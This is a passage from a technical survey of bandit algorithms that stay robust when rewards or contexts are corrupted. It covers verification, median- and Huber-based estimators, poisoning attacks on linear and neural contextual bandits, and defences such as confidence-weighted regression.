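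If the website used the margins of ordinary successive elimination and set δ to one in a million, exploration would take about 11,600 views of each advertisement. The site would have to verify 23,200 rewards, or 2.3% of the total, and its regret would be about 1,160. If the gap is very small, Secure-ETC may still be exploring and verifying when the run ends. Secure-UCB, which mixes checks into UCB's normal exploration, has guarantees of the same order. Rangi and colleagues also prove that a learner can't keep its regret logarithmic if the number of checks grows more slowly than log T.

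A fixed limit on checks weakens the guarantee. If the learner can verify only B rewards and the adversary can falsify all the others, regret on the hardest problems is at least on the order of T√(K/B). With two arms and 10,000 checks, the learner can't reliably detect a gap of about 0.014 between the arms, and missing it adds about 14,000 to regret over a million rounds. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total is at least on the order of T^(2/3).

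Verification can also supplement a robust algorithm. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm and then keeps the arm's average close to its verified average. With 5,000 checks per arm and a 1% chance of error, the permitted distance is 0.023 plus a sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap. Against a weak adversary, this replaces C in BARBAR's bound with the smaller of C and roughly T/√(B/K), so checks help most when the corruption budget C is very large. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong adversaries that requires knowing C, and leave the case of unknown C open.

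Whether a check helps depends on what it can detect. A secure connection stops an intruder from changing clicks on their way to the learner, but to guard against a bot that views A and never clicks, the site would have to verify that the visitor was real.

### Smaller or rarer changes

Restricting rewards to their valid range gives little protection. Rangi and colleagues prove that in a long run of T rounds, UCB pulls every arm at least log(T/2) times, or about 13 times in a million rounds, whatever rewards between 0 and 1 it sees. An adversary whose total changes grow more slowly than log T therefore can't force linear regret. But the restriction raises the total change an attack needs only from order √log T, when individual changes are unlimited, to order log T. A learner can enforce the restriction by clipping the rewards it receives, as Di and Gu note for linear bandits.

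A much tighter limit on each change does help. If the adversary can shift any reward by at most 0.02, it can't reverse the order of two arms whose means differ by more than 0.04, even if it falsifies every round. The learner can add 0.02 to every margin instead of C/n. But the learner may still confuse arms that are closer together, and losing 0.02 per round adds up to 20,000 over a million rounds. Such a limit makes sense for a sensor with a known maximum error, but not for clicks, since a false click always changes the reward by 1.

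Limiting how often the adversary acts helps if it has to choose its rounds in advance. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies contextual bandits in which the adversary chooses, before the run starts, at most C rounds to corrupt. If the learner knows C, its regret over T rounds is on the order of √(TD(C + log M)), up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the difficulty of the problem and M is the number of reward functions the learner considers possible. This is sublinear in T whenever C is, and it doesn't depend on the size of the changes.

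A strong adversary can evade this kind of limit by choosing when to attack. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, it needs to attack only on the order of log T times. Forcing it to wait between attacks may not help either, since the fake records of Zeng and colleagues worked even in batches with pauses between them. Limiting the share of each arm's rewards that the adversary can falsify is more effective. If it can falsify only one in fifty views of each advertisement, it can lower A's apparent click rate from 0.6 to 0.58 and raise B's from 0.5 to 0.52, so A still looks better.

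## Robust averages when a fixed share of the data is false

Limiting the share of false clicks protects a website because each false click changes the reward by at most 1. Many other rewards have no fixed range. A faulty sensor can report any number, and a typing error can add two zeros. A single false value could exceed any corruption budget, so researchers limit the share of false values instead of their size.

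In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber introduced the version of this limit in which each observation is false with probability η. Niss and Tewari instead cap the false share of each arm's rewards at η.

### One false count among ten

Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, give the example of a beekeeper who chooses among treatments for varroa mites, a parasite of bees. The reward is the number of dead mites, which the beekeeper counts by hand. Suppose ten weekly counts for one treatment are 92, 94, 96, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108. Their mean is 100. If the beekeeper writes 9,200 instead of 92, the mean rises to about 1,011.

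Three other kinds of average barely move:

- **Median.** This is the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values. It rises from 100 to 101.
- **Trimmed mean.** This discards a share α of the values at each end and averages the rest. With α at 10%, it discards 94 and 9,200 and gives 101.75.
- **Huber's estimator.** Each value pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance, but never more than a limit β. The estimate is the point where the pulls balance. With β at 10, that is 102, as if the false count had been 112.

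A very large β turns Huber's estimator into the ordinary mean, and a very small one turns it into the median.

These methods help little with clicks, because advertisements with click rates of 0.3 and 0.2 both have a median of 0, and there are no extreme values to trim. When data have a limited range, that range protects the mean from false values only if it is narrow. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, consider a survey of academic salaries between zero and a million dollars, where 10% false answers could move the mean by about $100,000. The median would move much less, because most salaries lie fairly close to it.

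### Gaps that no amount of data can reveal

With honest data, the error of an average shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. With contaminated data, part of the error remains.

Altschuler and colleagues show this with honest values spread evenly between −1 and 1. If η is 10%, the adversary can spread its false values evenly from −1.11 to −1 and from 1 to 1.11, so that the combined data lie evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. Honest values spread evenly between −0.89 and 1.11 could produce exactly the same data if the false values filled the range from −1.11 to −0.89. The honest median is 0 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, and it is impossible to tell which is right even from an infinite sample.

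If U is this unavoidable uncertainty for an arm, what matters to the learner is the effective gap:

effective gap = true gap − U for the best arm − U for the other arm

Suppose mite counts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10. With 10% false counts, U is about 1.4, so no method can reliably distinguish two treatments whose means differ by less than 2.8 mites. If the adversary can look at the counts before choosing which to falsify, the limit rises to about 5.1. For small η, the two limits are roughly 2.5ησ and 5ησ.

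A learner that can't detect a gap of this size may lose that much in every round, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Private and Robust Bandits* that the contamination adds at least on the order of ηT to the regret when extreme honest rewards are very rare. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most about 1, the term is √η × T. With 1% false data and a million rounds, ηT is 10,000 and √η × T is 100,000. The second term is larger because a genuine reward of 10 that occurs 1% of the time adds 0.1 to the mean, and false data can imitate it perfectly.

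### Using the median in UCB

*Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) replaces the average in UCB's index with the median. According to Niss and Tewari, the paper's guarantee covers normally distributed rewards and requires the corruption to be bounded, though the learner need not know the bound.

Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* that, without a limit, one false reward can defeat this algorithm. With probability η, the first reward from the best arm is false, and the adversary can make it hugely negative. The median of one value is that value, so the arm's index becomes so low that UCB never pulls the arm again and never collects the few true rewards that would correct the median.

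Their algorithm, med-E-UCB, therefore forces some exploration. By round t, every arm has had at least b log t pulls, where b is a constant. In the remaining rounds, the learner pulls the arm with the highest

median + √(ω log t/N)

where N is the arm's number of pulls and ω is a constant that has to be larger when rewards are thinly spread around the median. In their simulations, each arm gets at least 28 pulls before the index decides anything. If 12.5% of rewards are false, the chance that at least half of 28 are false is below two in a million.

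Guan and colleagues prove that regret is on the order of log T if η is small enough compared with the gaps. For the mite counts, their condition allows up to 19% false data when the best treatment kills 10 more mites than the next, but only 2% when it kills one more. These limits are close to the best possible, because no algorithm could tell the treatments apart above roughly 28% in the first case and 4% in the second.

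They prove a similar result for an ε-greedy rule that compares medians. This rule needs no extra exploration because its random pulls already supply enough data on every arm.

In simulations, ten arms had mean rewards of 2, 4 and so on up to 20, with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary falsified 12.5% or 30% of rewards by up to 1,800, lowering them for the best arm and raising them for the others. Over 100,000 rounds, both new algorithms had logarithmic regret, while standard UCB, standard ε-greedy, Exp3 and the median UCB of Kapoor and colleagues had linear regret.

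The simulations used less exploration than the theorem requires. They set b to 4, while the proof needs at least 43 when 12.5% of the data is false and more than 1,100 when 30% is false. The arms were also easy to tell apart, with gaps of at least two standard deviations.

Guan and colleagues also tested both algorithms on real radios, which chose among five channels while a jammer disrupted some transmissions. Both algorithms eventually chose the clearest channel every time. The test had only 2,000 rounds, one every two seconds.

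### Trimmed means and Huber's estimator in UCB

Niss and Tewari prove that a trimmed mean of n rewards is very probably within

σ/(1 − 2α) × (√(4 log t/n) + 4α√(6 log t))

of the true mean, provided that α is at least η. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not. Their algorithm, crUCB, adds only the first term to the trimmed mean. The second is the same for every arm, so including it wouldn't change which arm has the highest index.

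If η is small enough compared with the smallest gap, the regret is at most about 8σ√(KT log T), similar to UCB's worst case on clean data. For larger η, the bound has an additional term on the order of ασT.

HuberUCB, the algorithm of Basu and colleagues, uses Huber's estimator and needs only a finite variance. As n grows, its confidence width falls towards

2βη/(p − η)

where p is the probability that an honest reward lies within β/2 of the mean. The proof requires β to be at least 4σ. For symmetric rewards, regret is logarithmic if every gap exceeds four times this remaining width. Like med-E-UCB, HuberUCB first has to pull each arm a minimum number of times.

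The table applies these results to mite counts with a standard deviation of 10. The trimmed mean's figures are for 1,000 rounds.

| Estimator | Remaining error, 1% false | Remaining error, 10% false | Smallest gap the guarantee covers, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Huber's, β = 40 | 0.85 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.6 | 32 | 10.7 |

With 1% false data, no method could detect a gap smaller than about 0.25 mites. The median does best here partly because the example suits it. It matches the mean only when the honest rewards are symmetric, and its guarantee requires many of them to lie close to the middle. If the rewards are asymmetric, Huber's estimator can also be off by up to 2σ²/β, or 5 mites in this example. The trimmed mean's figures also cover an adversary that chooses which rewards to falsify. Such an adversary would roughly double the median's remaining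 error.

In simulations, the algorithms tolerate more contamination than their theorems cover. Niss and Tewari simulated 1,000 rounds with five arms and ratings from 0 to 10, where the best arm had a mean of 9 and the others 8. For this problem, the theorem covers contamination rates up to about 0.6%, but crUCB's regret rose only slightly when 5% or 10% of ratings, at random times, were false. Tsallis-INF was more affected. Assuming some contamination when there was none did little harm, which is useful because the learner has to set α in advance.

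Basu and colleagues tested HuberUCB on three arms with means of 0.1, 0.95 and 1 and frequent extreme rewards. The false rewards were centred on −1,000 for the best arm and 100 for the others. HuberUCB had logarithmic regret, while Exp3 and two algorithms designed for heavy tails had linear regret. But false values this extreme are easy to discount. With 2% false data, a careful adversary could make the two best arms impossible for any estimator to tell apart.

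Computing Huber's estimator from all past rewards in every round is slow. A faster version, SeqHuberUCB, recomputes it only when the number of rewards reaches a power of 2 and makes small corrections in between. Its regret bound is three to four times as large, but it performed about as well in most tests.

### Finding the best arm

Sometimes the learner only has to identify the best arm at the end. Altschuler and colleagues study how many pulls this takes when the best arm is the one with the highest median.

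One paper adapts successive elimination by comparing medians and starting with a minimum number of pulls per arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds the best arm after a number of pulls on the order of the sum of log(K/δ)/(effective gap)², ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The paper proves a nearly matching lower bound but reports no experiments.

The number of pulls needed rises steeply as the true gap nears the limit. With 10% false mite counts, a true gap of 5 shrinks to an effective gap of 2.2, so the learner needs about five times as many pulls as with clean data. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 0.2, and the learner needs more than 200 times as many.

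Some faster elimination methods don't carry over to contaminated data because they may drop the best arm whenever a nearly equal one survives, and do so again in later rounds. The small losses add up to a small total on clean data, but with contamination each replacement can add another unavoidable error. The learner therefore has to keep the best arm until it has dropped all the clearly worse ones.

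*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) studies how to find the arm with the highest mean. Wu and colleagues report that its method uses a trimmed mean and assumes that extreme uncorrupted rewards are very rare.

### When extreme rewards are genuine

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are fairly common. Suppose that one customer in a thousand places an order for $10,000 and all the others spend $5. The mean is about $15, but trimming 1% of the orders from each end lowers it to $5, because this removes the customers who bring in most of the money.

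With honest data, a learner can avoid this by trimming less as the sample grows. For Huber's estimator, a good choice of β is about σ√n. With this β, the estimator still limits the effect of one lucky order in a small sample, and its bias disappears as n grows.

The same choice of β fails if some of the data is false. For mite counts with a standard deviation of 10, β would be 1,000 after 10,000 counts. If 1% of the counts are hugely inflated, each pulls on the estimate with a force of 1,000, and together they shift it by about 10 mites. After a million counts, the shift is about 100 mites. Basu and colleagues point out that β has to stay bounded when data is contaminated, however large the sample.

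Median-of-means, another standard method for heavy tails, has a similar weakness. It splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme values can spoil only a few groups. But if 1% of the data is false and each group has 100 values, about 63% of the groups contain at least one false value.

When rewards are heavy-tailed but uncorrupted, regret can stay sublinear even if the gaps between arms are tiny. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* for rewards that depend on d features of each arm. When the noise has finite variance, regret over T rounds is on the order of d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is based on Huber's estimator and uses each observation only once, so it doesn't need to store the history. The proof assumes that the noise has mean zero, an assumption that false data can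 violate.

Basu and colleagues cite mite counts from beehives with a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation above 200, while a simple model of random deaths would predict a standard deviation of 10. They say it is hard to tell whether the extra spread comes from real variation or counting errors.

### Contextual bandits with contaminated rewards

When the expected reward depends on the context, an unusual reward may be false or may come from an unusual context. A robot arm, for example, may need far more torque in some positions than in others, although the torque needed in any given position is quite predictable.

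*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* gives an algorithm for this case, in which expected rewards are a linear function of the context and each reward is false with a probability η below 1/2. Its clean regret is on the order of

ησ√(K log(1/η)) × T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The first term depends on the noise σ in a given context, but not on how much expected rewards vary between contexts. The algorithm alternates between fitting a linear model and giving each data point a new weight. Methods that minimise a convex loss, such as Huber's, can't achieve the same accuracy. On some problems, their squared error also grows with the range of the expected rewards.

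The result depends on the false rewards occurring at random. Suppose that 10% of a website's visitors come from one country. An adversary that can choose which 10% of the rewards to falsify can falsify every reward from those visitors, and the site learns nothing true about them. The same happens if the adversary can alter the context as well as the reward in a random 10% of rounds, because it can then invent visitors from that country.

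### False data at the start of a run

The attack on successive elimination needed 190 false non-clicks among the better advertisement's first 317 views. If η is 5%, only about 16 of those 317 rewards would normally be false. Niss and Tewari's rule is especially protective early on, because under a 10% limit an arm's first nine rewards must all be genuine.

Real adversaries don't have to spread their false data evenly. Niss and Tewari also simulated an adversary that breaks their rule by placing all its false rewards at the start. Every algorithm they tested did poorly, including crUCB, although Tsallis-INF and a relative of Exp3 recovered somewhat. BARBAR can recover from such an attack if the run is long enough, but 1,000 rounds would not complete its first epoch, in which it pulls arms at random. Niss and Tewari leave short runs as an open problem.

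## Linear and contextual bandits

The guarantees for ordinary bandits get worse as the number of arms grows, because the learner has to test each arm separately, which a shop with 50,000 products can't do. In a linear bandit, each arm has d numerical features, and its expected reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to estimate only d weights, and each reward affects its estimates for many arms. A false reward can therefore distort its estimates for arms it has never pulled.

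### The linear model and its confidence ellipsoid

Write x for a feature vector and θ for the unknown weights. The expected reward is

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

In one version of this model, all arms share the same weights θ, and each arm has its own features. In the other, each arm has its own θ, and the features describe the visitor. False rewards for one arm affect the estimates for other arms only when the arms share weights.

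The learner usually estimates θ by ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

sum over past rounds of (reward − θ·x)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The λ term keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce. A matrix V, equal to λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over past rounds, records how much data the learner has in each direction. The uncertainty about an arm with features x is

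u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in the others. LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this problem, pulls the arm with the highest value of

estimated reward + β × u(x)

where β is the radius of the ellipsoid, on the order of √d without corruption. If every arm has a feature of its own, V simply counts pulls and LinUCB works like UCB. Its clean regret is on the order of d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

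### One false reward in a rarely seen direction

Suppose a shop scores its advertisements on two features, their emphasis on price and their emphasis on quality. It has recorded 9,999 views of advertisements with features (1, 0) and four of advertisements with features (0, 1). With λ = 1, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 10,000 and 5.

An adversary now changes one reward by 1. If the reward is for a price advertisement, the estimated weight for price moves by 1/10,000, or 0.0001. If it is for a quality advertisement, the estimated weight for quality moves by 1/5, or 0.2, which is 2,000 times as far. In the quality case, the estimated click rate of an advertisement with features (0.6, 0.8) changes by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even if the shop has never shown that advertisement.

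Data are often this uneven after successful learning. Once LinUCB has found a good price advertisement, it mostly shows similar ones and collects little data in other directions.

### Poisoning a log for one kind of reader

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) considers a news site whose algorithm has separate weights for each article and is updated every night. An intruder edits the day's rewards so that the site will show a chosen article to one kind of reader, such as people with certain political views.

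The edits leave the recorded contexts unchanged, so they affect the estimated rewards but not the exploration bonuses. The smallest edit is therefore the solution to a convex quadratic program with one linear constraint per rival article. Liu and Shroff later used a similar program for ordinary bandits.

The program has a solution unless, for both the target and some rival, the log contains nothing relevant to the chosen reader. Edits then can't change either estimate, and the rival still ranks above the target if its bonus is large enough. More data usually removes this obstacle, so a longer log can expose more kinds of reader to attack.

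Ma and colleagues tested the attack on click data from Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles, six features and a log of 8,000 visits. In each case, the target was the article with the lowest index for the chosen reader.

| Type of reader attacked | Rewards flipped | Test visits with a different article |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 82 | 54% |
| Medium frequency | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 19 | 50% |

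All the flips turned non-clicks on the target article into clicks. A weakness of the attack is that half the site's readers suddenly get different articles (last column), which the site might notice. But in simulations with five arms, the median share of affected contexts fell from 43% to 3.5% as the number of features grew. An attack on a system with many features may therefore have little visible effect outside its target group.

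### Altering rewards and contexts during a run

An attacker who is present during the run can use the methods already described for ordinary bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that replaces every reward from a non-target arm with random noise around zero. In the paper's model, all true mean rewards are positive and each arm has its own weights, so the target looks best for every visitor. Any learner with sublinear regret then pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Against LinUCB, the number of rounds in which the learner pulls another arm grows only like a power of log T.

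Their other attack changes the context and leaves the reward alone. Suppose a visitor's context is a single number, 1, and that article A earns 0.6 per unit of context while the target earns 0.2:

1. The attacker sees that LinUCB is about to choose A and multiplies the context by 4.
2. LinUCB still chooses A, because multiplying the context multiplies every article's index by the same factor.
3. The real visitor hasn't changed, so the average reward is still 0.6. LinUCB records it for a context of 4 and concludes that A earns 0.15 per unit.
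4. For the next visitor with a context of 1, A looks worse than the target.

The attacker has to predict LinUCB's choices and know a lower bound on the target's reward. Garcelon and colleagues argue that an advertiser could get this bound from its own past campaigns. A site could undo this particular attack by rescaling every context to the same length. Garcelon and colleagues also study malware that falsifies only one person's browsing history, from that person's computer, and give conditions under which this is enough to control what the site shows them.

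An attacker can also steer LinUCB by replacing the arm it chooses. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes an attack that needs on the order of log² T replacements over T rounds if the attacker knows the model, and log³ T if not.

### When a linear bandit is hard to attack

Shared weights can protect a learner. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with three arms and true weights θ = (1, 1):

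| Arm | Features | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

An attacker wants LinUCB to pull arm 1 in almost every round. It can't falsify arm 1's rewards throughout, because the total corruption would grow in proportion to T. LinUCB therefore learns from uncorrupted data that θ₂ is 1. Whatever its estimate of θ₁, its estimates for arms 2 and 3 are then 2 + θ₁ and 2 − θ₁. Lowering one of these raises the other, so at least one is always 2 or more, and arm 1 can't look best.

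Without arm 3, the attack works because the attacker can generate false rewards as if θ were (−2, 1), which leaves arm 1's expected reward at 1 and lowers arm 2's to 0.

In general, the attacker needs false weights within the normal range that leave the target's mean reward unchanged and put every other arm's below it by some margin. Finding the largest possible margin is a convex program, and Wang and colleagues prove that an attack that needs little corruption exists against every learner with sublinear regret exactly when this margin is positive. When it isn't, even ordinary LinUCB resists such attacks. Ordinary bandits are always vulnerable because their arms share no features, so the attacker can lower each rival's reward separately.

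The protection applies to one target at a time. In the example, an attacker could promote arm 3 by generating rewards as if θ were (−1, 0). Arm 3's reward would stay at 1, while arms 1 and 2 would appear to give 0 and −1. The learner would lose 2 per round, the same as if it had pulled arm 1. An attacker who only wants to cause harm can promote any bad arm that the geometry does not protect.

An attacker who doesn't know θ must first measure the target's true reward. In Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack, the attacker fakes an environment in which the target is best, so that LinUCB pulls it often. After about √T rounds, the attacker solves the convex program with the measured reward and, if the margin is positive, switches to the resulting false weights. The total corruption is on the order of T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and rises to T^(4/5) against the robust phased elimination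 algorithm described below.

In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the attack steered both algorithms, though steering the robust one took more corruption. These tests included only problems that met the condition for an attack, so they don't show how common such problems are. The attack on LinUCB is also conspicuous when it switches weights, because it corrects all the target's earlier false rewards with a single reward, which can be hundreds of times the normal size in a long run. A system with a fixed reward range would reject that reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a test for sudden changes could expose the switch, and they leave attacks on learners with such a test for future work.

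### Learning how to poison contexts

Many recent contextual bandits replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attack such systems without seeing their rewards or internal parameters. Their attack, AdvBandit, observes only the contexts and the chosen arms:

1. It trains a neural network to imitate the victim, by inferring which rewards and uncertainties would explain the victim's choices. It retrains this network regularly because the victim keeps learning.
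2. It picks rounds in which an attack looks likely to succeed, costly to the victim and hard to detect.
3. It computes a small change to the context that makes the imitation favour a bad arm.
4. A second bandit algorithm adjusts three weights in this calculation. They control how strongly the attack favours the bad arm, how normal the altered context looks and how smoothly the changes vary over time.

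The experiments used data from Yelp, MovieLens and Disin and ran for 5,000 rounds. On Yelp, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against NeuralUCB and 66% against NeuralTS, a form of Thompson sampling. It succeeded 58% of the time against RobustBandit and 53% against R-NeuralUCB, which are both designed to resist corruption. Telikani and Gandomi report that the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks.

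With 200 attacks, R-NeuralUCB's regret averaged 673 over the three data sets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret in the attacked rounds is at most 200. The rest comes from ordinary learning and any later mistakes that the false contexts caused. The attack combines evasion and poisoning, because an altered context can mislead the victim immediately and also affect its later choices.

The paper's theorem is less convincing than its experiments. Its lower bound on the damage relies on attacks that alter the contexts too little to close the gap between the arms for a victim that knows the true reward function, so a well-trained victim should resist them.

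### Robust phased elimination

Bogunovic and colleagues adapt successive elimination to shared weights and a strong adversary. Their algorithm works in epochs:

1. From the surviving arms, the learner selects a small set whose features cover all directions well, and decides what share of the pulls each should get.
2. It pulls these arms in the chosen proportions, but gives each at least a minimum number of pulls. An arm with very few pulls would be an easy target.
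3. It averages each arm's rewards and estimates θ from the current epoch alone, so earlier corruption has no direct effect on the new estimate.
4. It drops every arm whose estimated reward is too far below the best. The permitted distance includes an allowance for chance and one for corruption.
5. The next epoch is about twice as long.

With ten features, the selected set contains at most about 750 arms, even if the shop has 50,000 products. The allowance for corruption is on the order of d^(3/2)C divided by the length of the epoch. An arm that survives because of it can cost that much per round in the next epoch, so the length cancels out and each epoch adds on the order of d^(3/2)C. If the learner knows C, its regret with K arms is on the order of

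√(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C log T

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

If C is unknown, the learner starts with a cautious guess and halves it in later epochs, which adds a C² term to the regret, as with ordinary bandits. The theorem for this version covers only budgets up to √T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T). For ten features and a million rounds, that is about 0.1, less than one false click. The result describes how regret grows in very long runs and offers no practical protection at this scale.

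Phased elimination has to pull the same arms repeatedly, which is impossible if the available arms change with every visitor. However, Bogunovic and colleagues show that if contexts vary enough at random, a learner that always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward is robust without deliberate exploration or knowledge of C, because its ordinary choices already produce data in every direction.

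*Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) assumes only that the contexts come from a fixed distribution. It treats each possible θ as an artificial arm. Pulling that arm means choosing the action that would be best for the current visitor if θ were the true parameter, and the arm's features are the features of those actions averaged over visitors. This turns a changing set of arms into a fixed one. Against a weak adversary with an unknown budget, regret is on the order of d√T + d^(3/2)C, up to logarithmic factors.

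### Giving uncertain records less weight

If contexts can change arbitrarily, the obvious defence is to widen LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid. One unit of corruption can move the estimate by up to about 1 in the units of the radius β, so the radius must grow from about √d to √d + C. LinUCB multiplies this radius by the uncertainty in every round, so C multiplies √T in the regret.

Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use a wider ellipsoid against a weak adversary and prove regret on the order of dC√T when C is known. With ten features, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 100, that is a million, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound is not useful. Their algorithm for unknown C samples among several ellipsoids, as the multi-layer race samples among layers, and its regret bound has a factor of C² instead of C.

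He and colleagues keep the ellipsoid small by changing the regression. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward plus β × u(x), as LinUCB does.
2. It gives the new record the weight w = min(1, α/u(x)), where α is a fixed threshold.
3. It updates θ by weighted ridge regression, multiplying the record's squared error by w. The record also adds w × xxᵀ to V instead of xxᵀ.

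The weight depends on the features and the earlier data, not on the reward. The algorithm limits the influence of any record that could move the estimate far, without trying to detect whether its reward is corrupted.

Changing one reward by c moves the estimate by at most c × w × u(x) in the ellipsoid's units. The weight w is at most α/u(x), so this shift is never more than cα. A strong adversary gains nothing by waiting for a rare direction, because the weight falls as fast as the uncertainty u(x) rises. Corruption totaling C moves the estimate by at most αC. He and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which limits this shift to about √d. That is about the same as the error from chance, so the radius only roughly doubles, however large C is.

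Suppose the shop switches to this method after its 10,003 views, with α = 0.1. Price advertisements have an uncertainty of 0.01 and keep their full weight. The next quality advertisement has an uncertainty of 0.45 and gets a weight of 0.22. If an adversary changes its reward by 1, the estimated coefficient for quality moves by 0.04, compared with 0.17 in ordinary regression.

Uncorrupted records in rare directions also get less weight, so the learner needs more of them. Starting with no data and λ = 1, it needs about 180 observations in a new direction to reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, compared with 99 in ordinary regression.

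### Why the regret is d√T + dC

The proof adds up the uncertainties of the arms that the learner pulls:

1. As long as the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the regret in any round is at most 2β × u(x).
2. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most the order of √(dT), as in the proof for uncorrupted data.
3. In the other rounds, w equals α/u(x), so u(x) equals w × u(x)²/α. The sum of w × u(x)² is at most on the order of d, up to a logarithm, because each pull reduces the uncertainty in its direction. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to about d/α, which is √d × C.
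4. Multiplying both sums by the radius, which is on the order of √d, gives d√T + dC.

With ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 100, this bound is about 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. He and colleagues also prove a bound of d²/Δ + dC, where Δ is the smallest gap, which is much lower for long runs with clear gaps.

Neither term in d√T + dC can be much smaller in general. Even without corruption, the hardest problems force regret on the order of d√T. For the corruption term, Bogunovic and colleagues use d arms with one separate feature each. This makes the problem an ordinary bandit with K = d, so the KC lower bound for strong adversaries becomes dC. Against a weak adversary, the best possible corruption term is √d × C, where C sums the largest change in each round. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues achieved this rate in 2024 for a fixed set of arms.

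When C is unknown, He and colleagues run the algorithm with an assumed budget of √T. Regret stays on the order of d√T, with no C² term, as long as the true budget is at most √T. Above √T, the regret can be linear. They also show that any algorithm with low regret on clean data can suffer linear regret once the budget is on the order of that clean regret divided by d. Here that threshold is also √T, so no algorithm with the same clean regret can tolerate a budget of a higher order.

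The method is less efficient when the linear model is slightly wrong. If every mean reward deviates from the weighted sum by up to 0.01, the deviations count as corruption of up to 10,000 over a million rounds. With ten features (d = 10), the bound's corruption term is then 100,000. For algorithms designed for small, steady errors, the term is about 32,000, because their bounds have a factor of √d instead of d. He et al. leave open whether their algorithm can match this.

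### When the true weights also change

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses a new θ in every round, and the learner competes with the best single arm over the whole run. In October 2026, Di and Gu studied a version in which a strong adversary also corrupts the observed rewards.

Weighted regression doesn't work here because it pools past rewards to estimate one fixed θ, but θ changes. Treating the false rewards as part of the changing θ doesn't work either. The environment sets θ before the learner draws an arm, while the strong adversary alters the reward afterwards, and the alteration can depend on the arm in a way that no weighted sum of the features reproduces. Regret is also measured on the clean rewards, so a learner that did well on the false rewards could still have high regret.

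Dividing each observation by the probability of the pulled arm, as Exp3 does, is unsafe against a strong adversary. Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, instead gives each arm a radius, a number that controls how sensitive the arm's reward estimate is to a false observation. The radii can only grow. The algorithm then chooses the probabilities using follow-the-regularised-leader, the method behind Tsallis-INF, with an entropy term weighted by the radii and an adjustment that cancels the errors from corruption and chance.

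For K arms and a known budget, the regret is, with high probability, √(dT log K) + dC up to logarithmic factors. For an infinite set of arms, a fine grid gives d√T + dC, the same as for fixed weights. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC. With ten features and a million rounds, the term that does not depend on C falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so no fast algorithm with this guarantee is known yet.

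The table compares the bounds for ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. When C is unknown, confidence weighting assumes a budget of 1,000. As before, C is counted differently for weak and strong adversaries.

| Method | Problem | Adversary | Is C known? | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ellipsoid | changing arms | weak | yes | dC√T | 1,000,000 |
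| Robust phased elimination | fixed arms | strong | yes | √(dT) + d^(3/2)C | 6,300 |
| Artificial arms | random contexts | weak | no | d√T + d^(3/2)C | 13,200 |
| Confidence weighting | changing arms | strong | yes | d√T + dC | 11,000 |
| Confidence weighting | changing arms | strong | no | d√T if C is at most √T | 20,000 |
| CRW-FTRL with a grid | changing weights | strong | yes | d√T + dC | 11,000 |

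### Resource limits and fairness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, extend robust learning to problems with limited resources. In these problems, a false report of how much an action consumes also distorts the recorded balance, the prices that guide later choices and the time at which the learner stops. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, show that an adversary with a small corruption budget can make a platform favour some sellers without justification throughout a long run, while the order of the platform's regret stays the same. They also give a fair algorithm for linear rewards with regret on the order of log² T + C.

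## Reinforcement learning with changing states

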